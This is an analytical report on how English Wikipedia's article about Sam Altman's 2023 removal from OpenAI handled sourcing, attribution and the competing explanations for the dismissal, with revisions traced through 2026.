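# How Wikipedia covered Sam Altman's removal from OpenAI

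## The five days at OpenAI and Wikipedia's rules for breaking news

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned to the job five days later. By 19 November, before the outcome was known, volunteers had created a separate article about the events on English Wikipedia, the free online encyclopedia written by its readers. Editors have revised the article, titled "Removal of Sam Altman from OpenAI", ever since. In this report, "the event article" refers to that page, not to Wikipedia's biography of Altman.

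The public learned almost at once that Altman had been dismissed, but not why. People who knew something about the reasons spoke to reporters, mostly anonymously, and Wikipedia's editors had to work from what the reporters wrote.

### The dismissal and the return

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital through a for-profit arm, in which Microsoft came to hold a minority stake. The nonprofit's board kept control of the whole organization, and investors had no vote. OpenAI (2023) noted in its announcement of the dismissal that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

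OpenAI's board had six members that November: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The bylaws let a majority, four of the six, remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

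OpenAI's board told Sam Altman of its decision by video call on Friday, November 17, 2023, minutes before removing him as chief executive. The public announcement said he was removed because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman was removed as board chairman but was expected to stay at the company. He resigned within hours.

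Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and on Sunday he was at OpenAI's offices to negotiate it. The board instead replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered to have Altman and Brockman lead a new AI research team. The same day, about 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did. They included Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman.

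A deal followed late on Tuesday, and Altman was chief executive again on Wednesday 22 November. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, chaired a new interim board, whose other members were the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only director who remained from the old board. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation, which a law firm finished in March 2024.

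### How a Wikipedia article is made

Volunteers write and edit Wikipedia, with no editor-in-chief to assign stories or approve text. They can change most pages from a web browser without opening an account, according to *HelloFresh* (2024), a study that tests language models on real Wikipedia edits. Each change goes live immediately and any other user can undo it, although some pages are protected against vandals. By the study's count, users made around 7 million edits in January 2024 and reverted some 300,000, roughly 4 per cent.

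Wikipedia saves each edit as a new revision, with the time, the editor's name or an anonymous label, and a comment on the change, and the full history is public, according to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023). Anyone can therefore look up what readers saw on a given evening and who changed it the next morning.

Editors who disagree about an article discuss it on the article's talk page. Under Wikipedia's "What Wikipedia is not" policy, talk pages are only for discussing how to improve the article. An editor can argue there that the second paragraph overstates Sutskever's part, but the page is not for debating whether Altman deserved to be removed. Under the same policy, editors are supposed to settle disputes by reaching consensus through argument. They may use a straw poll to test opinion, but the poll does not decide the outcome.

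Editors start articles within minutes of a major disaster, according to a summary of earlier research in *Black Lives Matter in Wikipedia* (2016). They also work together differently on breaking news. In *Staying in the Loop*, Keegan, Gergle and Contractor (2012) compared 229 articles about commercial airline accidents between 1990 and 2009, excluding hijackings and terrorism. Editors had started 76 of the articles within 96 hours of the accident, and the researchers classed these as "breaking". Editors started the other 153 later, including 109 about accidents that happened before Wikipedia existed.

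For each article, the researchers drew a network in which each editor is a point and each saved revision is an arrow linking its editor to the editor who saved the previous version. The arrows form a long chain when people edit once and leave, and loops when they return to revise one another's text. The researchers then used regression to see how the shape of the network varied with the delay between accident and article, holding constant the number of editors, the number of deaths and whether the crash happened in a developed country. Articles begun sooner after the accident had tighter networks, in which the greatest distance between any two editors was shorter and editors were more likely to revise in clusters. Delay had no significant effect on average closeness, one of the four measures. As time passed after an event, the editing pattern on breaking articles became more like that on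 ordinary ones.

The study is good evidence that people who write up fresh news keep rereading and reworking one another's sentences, but it did not measure whether they get the facts right. Air crashes are also an easier case, because an official investigator will normally publish a cause and editors can wait for it. Nobody was obliged to publish a finding about OpenAI's board.

Brian Keegan looked at seven Wikipedia articles about mass shootings and, according to the Daily Dot, found that relatively inexperienced editors did most to shape the text in the first hours, while people who had worked on several such articles tended to arrive late. Seven articles on one kind of event is a small sample. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (2024), a study of editors covering Russia's war in Ukraine, found that they were fairly satisfied with the main article on the invasion, which had many readers and therefore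 many editors watching it, but worried about side articles that nobody was watching. If the same holds for corporate news, the article on Altman's removal probably had the most people checking it in its first week, when its sources were weakest.

### The rules those editors work under

Wikipedia's rules are wiki pages that editors can revise. The wordings below date from spring 2024, about half a year after the dismissal. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025), a guide for scholars studying the site's neutrality, says the policies have become stable in recent years but still urges care in judging old edits by them.

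Under Wikipedia's basic rule, verifiability, editors may add only what a reliable source has already published, however sure they are that something is true. They must cite a source for every quotation and for anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. An OpenAI engineer who had heard the board's reasons first-hand could not have added them to the article until a reputable outlet had published them. Editors can also agree to leave out a well-sourced fact that does not improve the page, and an exceptional claim needs several high-quality sources.

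An editor could follow that rule in every sentence and still combine the sentences to imply a claim that no source makes. Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids this. One of its examples pairs the United Nations' aim of keeping the peace with the 160 wars since its founding. Both halves may have good sources, but together they imply a failure that neither source reports. In the OpenAI case, one newspaper might report that Sutskever worried about the dangers of AI and another that he helped to remove Altman. An editor could include both reports, but would need a source that connected them to write that he acted *because* of the worry.

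When reliable sources conflict, Wikipedia editors should keep a neutral point of view. Under the verifiability policy, this means representing the significant published views fairly, roughly in proportion to their prominence, and saying in the text who holds each one. If one newspaper attributed the dismissal to AI safety and another to a loss of trust, the article should include both explanations and name the newspaper that gave each.

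Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy sets stricter rules for claims about living people on any page, so it covered Altman and each of the directors in the event article as well as in their own biographies. Editors must remove poorly sourced contentious claims immediately, without waiting for discussion. An allegation against a public figure needs more than one reliable third-party source, and the article should present it as an allegation and report any denial. If a colleague accused Altman of lying to a director, for example, a single story would not be enough. For biographies, the policy also expressly rejects the view of some Wikipedians that an unbalanced article does little harm because someone will eventually fix it.

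Wikipedia was eight months old on 11 September 2001, and its editors produced a mass of material after the attacks. According to *A History of Newswork on Wikipedia* (Keegan, 2013), this material led to a set of policies distinguishing Wikipedia from a news source and from a memorial. The current "What Wikipedia is not" policy encourages articles on significant current events but bans first-hand reporting, and editors should not give breaking news more emphasis than other information. A volunteer who saw Altman enter OpenAI's offices on 19 November, for example, could not have added the sighting. Wikinews, a sister site, accepted first-hand reporting until it stopped taking contributions in May 2026.

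An event must meet Wikipedia's standard of "notability" to have its own page. Under the guideline *Notability (events)*, an event probably qualifies if it has lasting consequences or receives serious, sustained coverage from a range of sources. A burst of headlines is not enough. In January 2009, for example, the press reported that a man was on his way to assassinate George W. Bush, but days later the story had shrunk to a routine arrest. *Notability (events)* advises editors to begin with a section in an existing article and split it off later if coverage lasts. For the events at OpenAI, that would have meant starting in the company's article or Altman's biography.

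The guideline also advises people who want such pages deleted to wait a few days, since deletion debates about breaking news rarely end in agreement to delete. For a major unexpected event, such as the death of Michael Jackson, editors will almost certainly keep even an article started the same day. On 19 November 2023 it was not obvious whether the OpenAI boardroom dispute was a major event of that kind or a minor news story.

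Under Wikipedia's no original research policy, breaking news stories count as primary sources, like diaries or eyewitness accounts. Editors may take plain facts from them but need a later, more reflective source for any interpretation. They could cite Friday evening's coverage to say that Murati was now interim chief executive, but not to support their own theories about what her appointment meant. Wikipedia also advises editors to wait a day or two before adding details, distrust anonymous sources and reports that merely credit other media, and replace early accounts once better ones exist.

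### What the rules could not settle

On 18 November Fortune (2023) called Altman's exit "sudden and mostly unexplained". OpenAI's announcement had given a general reason but no example. Most of what the press added over the next few days came from unnamed insiders. An editor who strictly applied Wikipedia's caution about anonymous sources would have kept the board's own sentence and cut nearly everything else about why Altman was removed, which was what most readers wanted to know.

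Wikipedia's verifiability policy classes press releases and company websites as self-published, and editors may not use self-published material for claims about other living people. Read literally, the policy barred editors from citing OpenAI's announcement alone for a statement about Altman's candour. They could cite a newspaper that quoted the announcement, even though quoting it did not involve checking whether it was true.

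Wikipedia editors usually handle anonymous sourcing by attributing the claim to the news outlet, as in "according to Bloomberg News". This is honest and meets the neutrality rule, but it doesn't tell readers whether the informant sided with Altman or with the board, and both camps had reasons to talk to reporters that week. Under the verifiability rule, editors assess the publisher's fact-checking and reputation, so a story in a good newspaper passes regardless of who the informant was.

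Asking for several sources helps less than it seems to, because editors can't always tell whether the sources are independent. Under the notability guideline, editors deciding whether an event merits an article count a story and the reports that repeat it as one source. They could sensibly do the same when weighing an allegation, and this works if the second newspaper credits the first. But if two newspapers each cite "a person familiar with the matter", editors can't tell whether it is the same person.

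An editor who suspects that a leak is self-serving cannot say so in the article, because that would be original research. The rule does not apply to talk pages, where the editor can argue the point and ask others to cut the claim, soften it or attribute it more carefully. The outcome depends a good deal on who joins the discussion. If the claim stays, it may still be corrected when better-researched accounts appear months or years later. Editors are supposed to replace the first reports with these accounts, but they are volunteers and nobody is assigned to do it.

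## What the article first said about the board's reasons

The sentences quoted below come from later copies of the article about the event, but their footnotes suggest that they date from its first weeks. Nearly all the footnotes give retrieval dates in November or December 2023, often the day the source was published. A retrieval date suggests when an editor added a source, but the sentence it supports may have changed since.

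### The charge that Altman was not "consistently candid"

The only reason OpenAI gave on the day it removed Altman was that the board had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". The announcement ended by saying that the directors' fundamental responsibility was to advance OpenAI's mission. The directors were supposed to supervise Altman for the sake of that mission, and they felt they could not do so with what he told them.

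In the body of the event article, editors correctly attributed to the board the conclusion that Altman was not "consistently candid in his communications". They cited a Washington Post story from the same day, which fits Wikipedia's rule against relying on press releases for claims about living people. The quotation is accurate but stops just before "with the board", so a reader can't tell whether Altman had supposedly misled the directors, the staff or the public. It also omits the clause about hindering the board's work, which makes the charge look like a remark about his character.

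On 21 November a person familiar with the board's thinking gave a fuller account of its reasons, which appeared in Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023). According to this person, the directors saw the safe development of AI as their main job and felt they couldn't do it if they couldn't trust what Altman was telling them. In this account, distrust and safety were parts of the same complaint. Editors took only one point about the board's reasons from the story, that "growing discontent and distrust" drove the removal, so the event article presents distrust and safety as separate explanations.

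The board accused Altman of dishonesty without giving an example, which led people to guess at the reason. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog roundup published the day he was removed, followed the announcement with the comment "It sounds like there's something really bad." On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, tried to calm the staff with a memo, which Axios published in full in *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap wrote that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He called the affair a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board.

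In the event article, editors cited an internal memo that Axios had seen for the statement that "malfeasance" was not the cause. They left out the other causes Lightcap had ruled out, including safety. They also left out his own explanation, a breakdown in communication, which agreed with the board's statement.

The editors also did not name Lightcap as the writer, so a reader who sees only "an internal memo" could easily take it for the board's own explanation. Lightcap was not a director. He said the announcement had surprised management and that he was passing on what he had learned from talking to the board since. Further down the event article, editors cite a Bloomberg News report that he was pushing for a new board by Sunday.

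### Sutskever, from the video call to the apology

Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, posted soon after the dismissal that her sources put Sutskever "at the center of this". She said tension had grown between Sutskever and both Altman and Brockman over role and influence, and that he had persuaded the board to side with him. The Wall Street Journal ran a profile of Sutskever on 21 November. Wikipedia editors combined the two sources and wrote that, according to Swisher and the Journal, Sutskever was "instrumental" in Altman's removal.

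"Instrumental" could mean that Sutskever delivered the board's decision or that he persuaded the other directors to make it, and the evidence was firmer for the first. In a public post reported by Fortune, Brockman wrote that on Friday Sutskever had told Altman the board was firing him and, in a separate call, had told Brockman he was off the board. Brockman put his name to this account and had been on one of the calls himself. The Journal's headline also described Sutskever as the "genius" who gave Altman the news. But delivering the decision didn't show that he had instigated it, and Swisher relied on people she did not name for the claim that he had won over the other directors.

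Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes. If neither Altman nor Brockman would have voted for it, the votes of Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were as necessary as Sutskever's. Sutskever's role would differ from theirs if he led them, and The New York Times reported that he did, in a story that the Deccan Herald reprinted.

The same story gave two motives. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking told the Times that he was increasingly worried about the dangers of OpenAI's technology and thought Altman was neglecting them. Two of the three also said he objected to "what he saw as his diminished role".

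Editors of the event article handled this grievance less carefully. Citing a Bloomberg News story, they wrote that Altman "reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023" and that Sutskever "successfully appealed to several members of the board", without attributing either statement in the text. They also wrote that Sutskever and his allies opposed Altman's efforts to raise money for an AI chip because they thought he was unfairly using OpenAI's name. Editors named the journalists who made the vague claim that Sutskever was instrumental, but presented these more specific claims as established fact. If anything, Wikipedia's policy on living people would favor attributing the specific claims rather than the vague one.

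Sutskever spoke to the staff on Friday afternoon. Editors wrote that he "defended the ouster and denied accusations of a hostile takeover", and cited a New York Times column by Kevin Roose. Gruber (2023), a technology blogger, quoted the relevant lines. Roose's source was a person briefed on Sutskever's remarks, so the account was already second-hand when Roose received it. The same person said Sutskever had described pushing Altman out as necessary to protect OpenAI's mission of making AI beneficial to humanity. The editors left this reason out, although it was short and was about the closest thing to an explanation that anyone had from a sitting director.

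The Information, a technology news site, had a transcript of the meeting, and Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* reproduced some of the exchanges. Asked about the word "coup", Sutskever answered, "I can understand why you chose this word, but I disagree with this", and said that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. When somebody asked whether backroom removals were a good way to govern such an important company, he conceded that there was "not an ideal element to it". "Denied" is correct, but he was more equivocal than the word suggests. Editors were already citing The Information's story for another sentence, so they already had the better source.

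By Monday, Ilya Sutskever had changed sides. Editors, citing The Verge, wrote that he signed the employees' letter, "defected from the board" and "publicly apologized" for his part in its actions. He indisputably signed the letter, and "apologized" is a fair reading of his post, in which he said that he deeply regretted his part and had never intended to harm OpenAI.

"Defected from the board" is less exact, since Sutskever remained a director and the editors call him one in the same sentence. In his post, he said he regretted taking part but did not say that the board had been wrong about Altman's candour. A reader could easily infer that he had withdrawn the accusation, which makes the omission of the reason from Friday's meeting more serious. His memo to the other directors, which became public much later, set out his complaints in detail.

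### Whether the dispute was about safety

The Information was also early to report the safety explanation. In *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’*, Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported that the dismissal followed arguments among employees about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. Wikipedia's editors wrote that disagreements over safety "divided employees prior to Altman's removal". This matches the report well, since it also put the arguments before the dismissal without claiming that they caused it. However, the sentence comes directly after the one calling Sutskever instrumental, and many readers will infer that the arguments led to the dismissal.

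In the next sentence of the event article, editors wrote, citing The Atlantic, that the release of ChatGPT created divisions between a for-profit company "without considerations for the safety of artificial intelligence" and a cautious nonprofit. They added that Altman called these divisions "tribes" in a 2019 staff email. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so he can't have been describing divisions that it created. The phrase "without considerations for the safety" is also a sweeping charge against the commercial side of the company, and editors stated it as fact.

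In the early hours of Monday 20 November, Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote that he had checked on the board's reasoning before taking the job. He said the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that" (Shear, 2023). According to the event article, Shear "denied accusations that the removal was due to disagreements".

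Shear ruled out a specific disagreement about safety, but Wikipedia's editors wrote that he had ruled out disagreement altogether. That would be a strange position to take about a board that had just announced it had no confidence in its chief executive. It also conflicts with the event article's account of Sutskever and Altman quarrelling over chips and job titles. The editors cited a Vox explainer, but Shear's post was public and anyone could have compared the two. Adding "about safety" would have corrected most of the error.

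People who read Shear's post closely at the time argued that he would not have included the word "specific" in his denial unless safety had played some general part in the decision. His next words, that the reasoning was completely different, suggest otherwise. In a later interview, Shear said that he saw no significant difference between Altman's and the board's beliefs about the dangers of AI or how soon they might arrive, and that he personally thought the removal had nothing to do with it.

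Shear had reason to play down safety, because he needed to reassure customers and staff who wanted OpenAI to keep releasing products. In the same post he wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercialising its models. But unlike most commentators, he had asked the directors about their reasons, so the article should have reported his account accurately.

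The denial is also misplaced. Editors put it among the events of 17 November, two days before the board appointed Shear, and followed it with the statement that the board announced Altman's removal "thirty minutes later". Read literally, this means the announcement came half an hour after Shear's denial. Presumably somebody inserted the memo and the denial between two sentences that were originally together.

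Editors had cut the word "safety" from the event article's accounts of Lightcap's memo and Shear's post, so the article no longer included two on-the-record denials that safety was the issue. I see no need to suspect a motive, since editors often shorten sentences. But both cuts favored the safety explanation, and they came just before its most dramatic version appeared.

### The Q* report

On 22 November, after Altman's return had been agreed, Reuters (2023) reported that several staff researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two people familiar with the matter described the letter and an AI algorithm as key developments before the board acted. They also called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, which included concern about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. Reuters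 had been unable to see the letter, and its writers did not respond to requests for comment.

The project was called Q*, pronounced "Q-star". One of the sources told Reuters that some people at OpenAI thought it could be a breakthrough in the search for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work.

Editors almost immediately added a paragraph saying that the dismissal "might be linked to his alleged mishandling of a significant breakthrough", and that people had reportedly raised concerns with the board about Altman's response to it. The paragraph was properly hedged, but its claim differed from the one in the source. Reuters described the letter as a warning about a discovery. The complaint about commercialising too early was part of the longer list of complaints. Editors merged the two into an accusation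 that Altman had mishandled Q* itself.

They also left out that there were other grievances and that the reporters had never seen the letter, which readers would need to know to judge the story. They changed Reuters's two "people familiar with the matter" to "sources within OpenAI", though Reuters had not said the two were inside the company.

The paragraph's second source is an item from the computer-hardware site TweakTown, headlined "OpenAI made huge breakthrough before ousting Sam Altman, introducing Q*". In that headline, TweakTown stated as fact what one informant had described as the belief of some employees. TweakTown probably had no information of its own, since Reuters was the first to report on the letter. Fortune (2023) also covered the story and openly credited Reuters. If TweakTown was only repeating the Reuters story, its footnote added no independent support. Under the verifiability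 policy, exceptional claims need several good sources, and the claim of a discovery that might threaten humanity is surely exceptional.

An early version of the paragraph also described Q* as doing mathematics at "grad-school" level. The correct word was "grade-school", the American term for primary school. Fortune, following Reuters, described the system as solving "grade school level mathematics". By leaving out one letter, an editor made primary-school mathematics look like graduate work, which made it much easier to believe that Altman had been removed because of a frightening breakthrough. The mistake also hid the fact that the researchers were excited about what the method might lead to.

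It is unclear exactly when editors corrected it. One footnote to the Reuters story, internally labelled "gradeschool", has a retrieval date of 9 January 2024, so somebody may have checked the wording then. Editors had corrected it by April 2026, when Surf Wiki, a site that republishes Wikipedia articles, stored a copy.

The article's footnotes already included evidence against the Q* theory. The day before the Reuters story, an anonymous source told Axios that neither a single incident nor a massive recent leap in AI capability had led to the dismissal. Reuters had two anonymous sources to Axios's one, and someone close to the board might have wanted to play down a secret project, but the neutrality rule still called for both accounts. The editors cited Axios for "distrust" but left its source's denial out of the paragraph on Q*.

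### The Washington Post on Altman's conduct

The Washington Post published a different explanation on the same day as Reuters's Q* story. It covered Altman's past, including his departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran before leading OpenAI full-time. Editors retrieved the Reuters story within a day but recorded retrieving the Post's only on 8 December, when the Post published a second article on his conduct. The dates suggest that the Q* story was added to the event article about two weeks before the story about Altman's record as a manager.

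According to the Post's headline, Altman's polarising past "hints at" the board's reason for firing him. Editors wrote that, according to the Post, an alleged pattern of deception was "ostensibly" the reason Altman lost his place at Y Combinator and had "ultimately resulted in" his dismissal by OpenAI's board. They hedged the pattern and the Y Combinator claim, but they only attributed the link to his OpenAI dismissal to the Post, even though it was just a hint in the headline.

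The editors' summary of the December article is closer to its source. The Post reported that a small number of senior leaders had gone to the board that autumn and described Altman as psychologically abusive, and that their complaints were a major factor in the decision. The editors kept "major factor" but wrote "allegedly abusive behavior", leaving out "psychologically". That is a serious omission on a page about a living person, because "abusive" alone could suggest violence or sexual misconduct. They also left out that the complaints came from senior staff. That detail gave the allegation more weight and complicated the picture of a workforce united behind Altman.

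### The same events in Altman's biography

Wikipedia's biography of Altman covered the dismissal as one episode in his career. In a copy from early 2024, one sentence contains both the "candid" quotation and Sutskever's prominent role in the removal. Both had good sources, but combining them suggests that the complaint about candour was Sutskever's in particular, whereas the announcement had presented it as the whole board's conclusion. In the article about the removal itself, editors put Sutskever's role in the background section and the quotation in the account of 17 November.

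The biography also misspelled Sutskever's name and gave the wrong date for the agreement on Altman's return. Reuters reported that the agreement was reached late on Tuesday, 21 November. Wikipedia's article on the event has the correct spelling and date.

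## Revisions from March 2024 to late 2026

OpenAI announced the result of WilmerHale's outside review on 8 March 2024. The firm's lawyers had documents and interviews, while the press had relied mostly on leaks. Editors of the event article took four words from the review's findings.

### The outside review

A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board, its advisers and company executives. They examined the complaints about management and governance that the old board had received, and some other issues they found themselves.

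They found that the old board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the board's public statement had given its reasons accurately. They also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about "product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

The lawyers criticized the directors for acting hastily, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

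Editors of the event article kept only those last four words. They cited a Verge story headlined "OpenAI investigation says it was wrong to fire Sam Altman", but OpenAI's summary does not state that conclusion. They left out the finding on safety. Lightcap and Shear had already denied on the record that safety was the cause, so this was the third such denial that the article did not report in full.

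Another sentence about the review is wrong. Editors wrote that Altman agreed to an investigation, "selecting two lawyers from WilmerHale to conduct the inquiry", which, taken literally, means he picked his own investigators. The special committee hired the firm, and anyone could have used OpenAI's announcement to correct the sentence.

There are reasons to doubt that the review settled the matter. The committee belonged to the board that had brought Altman back, and outsiders could not check its published summary against the interviews. "Product safety" is also a narrow phrase that need not cover a chief executive misinforming directors about safety procedures. *OPENAI HAS FULL CONFIDENCE IN CEO SAM ALTMAN AFTER INVESTIGATION* (Techlife News, 2024) quoted a joint statement responding to the review, in which Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation,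 and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

In April 2026 editors added, citing The New Yorker, that WilmerHale's investigation had produced no publicly released written report. OODAloop (2024) had already noted, within days of the announcement, that OpenAI published only a summary. Editors also included the newer information that Altman recalled incoming directors receiving oral briefings and that someone involved disputed his recollection. Their use of "released" leaves it unclear whether a written report ever existed.

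### The failed good article review

In March 2024, the month of OpenAI's announcement, a volunteer reviewed the event article against Wikipedia's "good article" criteria and failed it. The reviewer asked editors to put the "candid" quotation in the lead (the opening paragraphs, which summarise the rest of the article), remove the word "reportedly" and replace weak sources with better ones. The reviewer also wanted the article to cover Altman's conflict with Toner and the fight over board seats. A copy from 23 November 2026 shows how editors had responded by then.

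The "candid" quotation is still only in the body. Judging by a retrieval date, an editor added a different quotation from the board's announcement to the lead in September 2025, saying that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". This describes the consequence of the board's complaint about Altman's candor, which is in the preceding sentence of the announcement.

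The lead now explains the dismissal without a hedge or an attribution. "Reportedly" appears only in the body, where it is used five times, including twice in the paragraph on Q*. The advice to delete the word is good only if the editor then names whoever did the reporting, because otherwise a rumour is presented as fact. One of the two footnotes supporting the lead's explanation is still the TweakTown item, which repeated the Reuters report under a more confident headline.

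Editors still have not mentioned Altman's attempt to remove Toner. They improved the coverage of board seats slightly by explaining that three directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had resigned and that this "allowed the remaining members to remove Altman", but they don't explain why the seats mattered so much. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, counted five directors loyal to Altman on the earlier board of nine, even without Sutskever. Three of Altman's allies then left without replacements, and the two sides were deadlocked over control of the board. Removing Toner would have shifted the balance back toward Altman.

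An editor also tagged the lead as too short in March 2024. The tag was still there in the copy of 15 March 2026 that appears in Longterm Wiki's *Removal and Reinstatement of Sam Altman from OpenAI (2023)*. By November 2026 editors had added a paragraph to the lead on who resigned and who replaced whom. They had also repeated in the lead the loose claim that Sutskever had defected from the board.

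### The lead's explanation of the dismissal

Editors changed the sentence about the cause of Altman's removal in the event article's lead several times. It is probably the most important sentence in the article, because many readers stop after the lead.

| Date of copy | Explanation in the lead |
|---|---|
| 11 May 2024 | "caused by" concerns about Altman's handling of AI safety |
| 24 January 2025 | concerns about Altman's handling of AI safety |
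| 15 March 2026 | "predicated by employee concerns" about his handling of AI safety, and allegations of abusive behaviour |
| 23 November 2026 | "predicated by employee concerns", led by Sutskever and Murati, about his handling of AI safety and commercialization, and allegations of lying and abusive behaviour |

In May 2024, the lead still gave safety as the cause of Altman's removal, although WilmerHale had ruled that out two months earlier. Editors had left out WilmerHale's account rather than weighing it against the safety explanation.

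"Predicated by" is probably a slip for "precipitated by", the verb in OpenAI's summary of the review. The switch to *employee* concerns fits the Reuters story in the footnote, about a letter from staff researchers. But it draws attention away from the four directors who voted Altman out, three of whom were not employees.

The November 2026 version is the best of the four because it includes the allegation of lying, which is much closer to what the board had complained of, but its sourcing is worse. In March 2026, the sentence cited a Washington Post story for the allegation of abusive behaviour. By November that footnote was gone, and the sentence had none for lying, commercialization or the roles of Sutskever and Murati. Editors may leave footnotes out of a lead if the body has them, which it does for lying and abuse but not for Murati's role. The lead describes her as one of Altman's chief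 accusers, and the body describes her as the interim chief executive who planned to rehire him, but the article doesn't explain how she came to be both.

### The evidence behind the changes

Toner gave her account on a podcast on 28 May 2024. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years kept the board from doing its job by withholding information, misrepresenting what was happening at the company and in some cases "outright lying". She also said the directors had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. Another Fortune article (2024) reported her allegations that Altman hadn't told the board he owned OpenAI's Startup Fund and had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

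Editors added this within two days and attributed most of it to Toner by name. They included her phrase "psychological abuse", although the sentence about the Post's December 2023 story, higher on the page, still has only "abusive". They made one bad mistake, writing that Altman had "been fired from Loopt", his first company, when Toner had said that managers there twice asked the board to fire him. They also left out the reply that Taylor and Summers published in The Economist, although editors should include denials under Wikipedia's policy on living people.

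The most detailed reporting came from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who was writing a book about Altman. The Journal ran an excerpt in March 2025, and Gruber linked to it on the 30th. Hagey finally gave examples of what the board had meant by a lack of candour. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt, Altman told directors in winter 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

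Other examples had little to do with safety. Murati complained to Altman about his management, and he responded by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not take her complaints to the board. He promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, that they could direct the company's research. He also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written, though McCauley had not said this. Thezvi thought this last lie alone justified firing him.

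Hagey's reporting also helps explain the board's silence in November 2023. Much of the directors' information had come from Murati, and they were reluctant to expose her. When they asked her to take over, they did not even tell her why they had fired Altman. The event article cites Hagey's work from the week of the dismissal but not from 2025, so its readers still don't learn why the board refused to explain itself.

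On 1 October 2025 Sutskever gave a deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining executives and of setting them against one another. He said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until other directors had left. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he also confirmed that he put screenshots in the memo. Many of these had come from Murati, and when a lawyer asked who had told him about one of the quarrels he described, Sutskever named her.

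Sutskever's memo and Hagey's account agree closely, but both seem to rest heavily on what Murati saw and saved, so they are not fully independent confirmations of the accusations.

The event article took its account of the memo from a 16,000-word New Yorker report by Farrow and Marantz, discussed in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). Two days after the report came out, editors cited it for a dossier of about 70 pages that Sutskever and others had compiled at the board's request. They quoted the dossier's charge of lying and added that Altman had allegedly misrepresented information to managers and directors, "particularly regarding safety issues". They left out the charges that he undermined executives and played them off against each other, so their summary gives safety more weight than the dossier does. Republic World put Sutskever's document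 at 52 pages. He had written a separate one about Brockman, which may account for some of the difference.

Several of the people involved testified when Musk's case came to trial in spring 2026. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Toner testified that there had been no single cause of the removal, according to Fortune (2026). Altman conceded "misunderstandings" but told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board", as quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

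The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had sued too late, so it didn't have to decide whether Altman had lied. But the witnesses, unlike Reuters's two anonymous sources in 2023, had given their names and faced questions from opposing lawyers. Editors have added nothing from the trial or the deposition to the event article. Wikipedia's policy on living people bars them from citing court transcripts for claims about Altman, but they can cite newspapers that covered the hearings.

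### Was the dismissal about safety?

Several of Altman's alleged deceptions concerned safety procedures, including those about the GPT-4 enhancements and the test in India. Hagey reported another, in which Altman told Murati that the legal department had exempted a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so. The directors also thought safety procedures were becoming more important. McCauley testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". On this view, the board could not have dismissed the lies as office politics, because it existed to keep a dangerous technology under control and Altman was misleading it about safety procedures.

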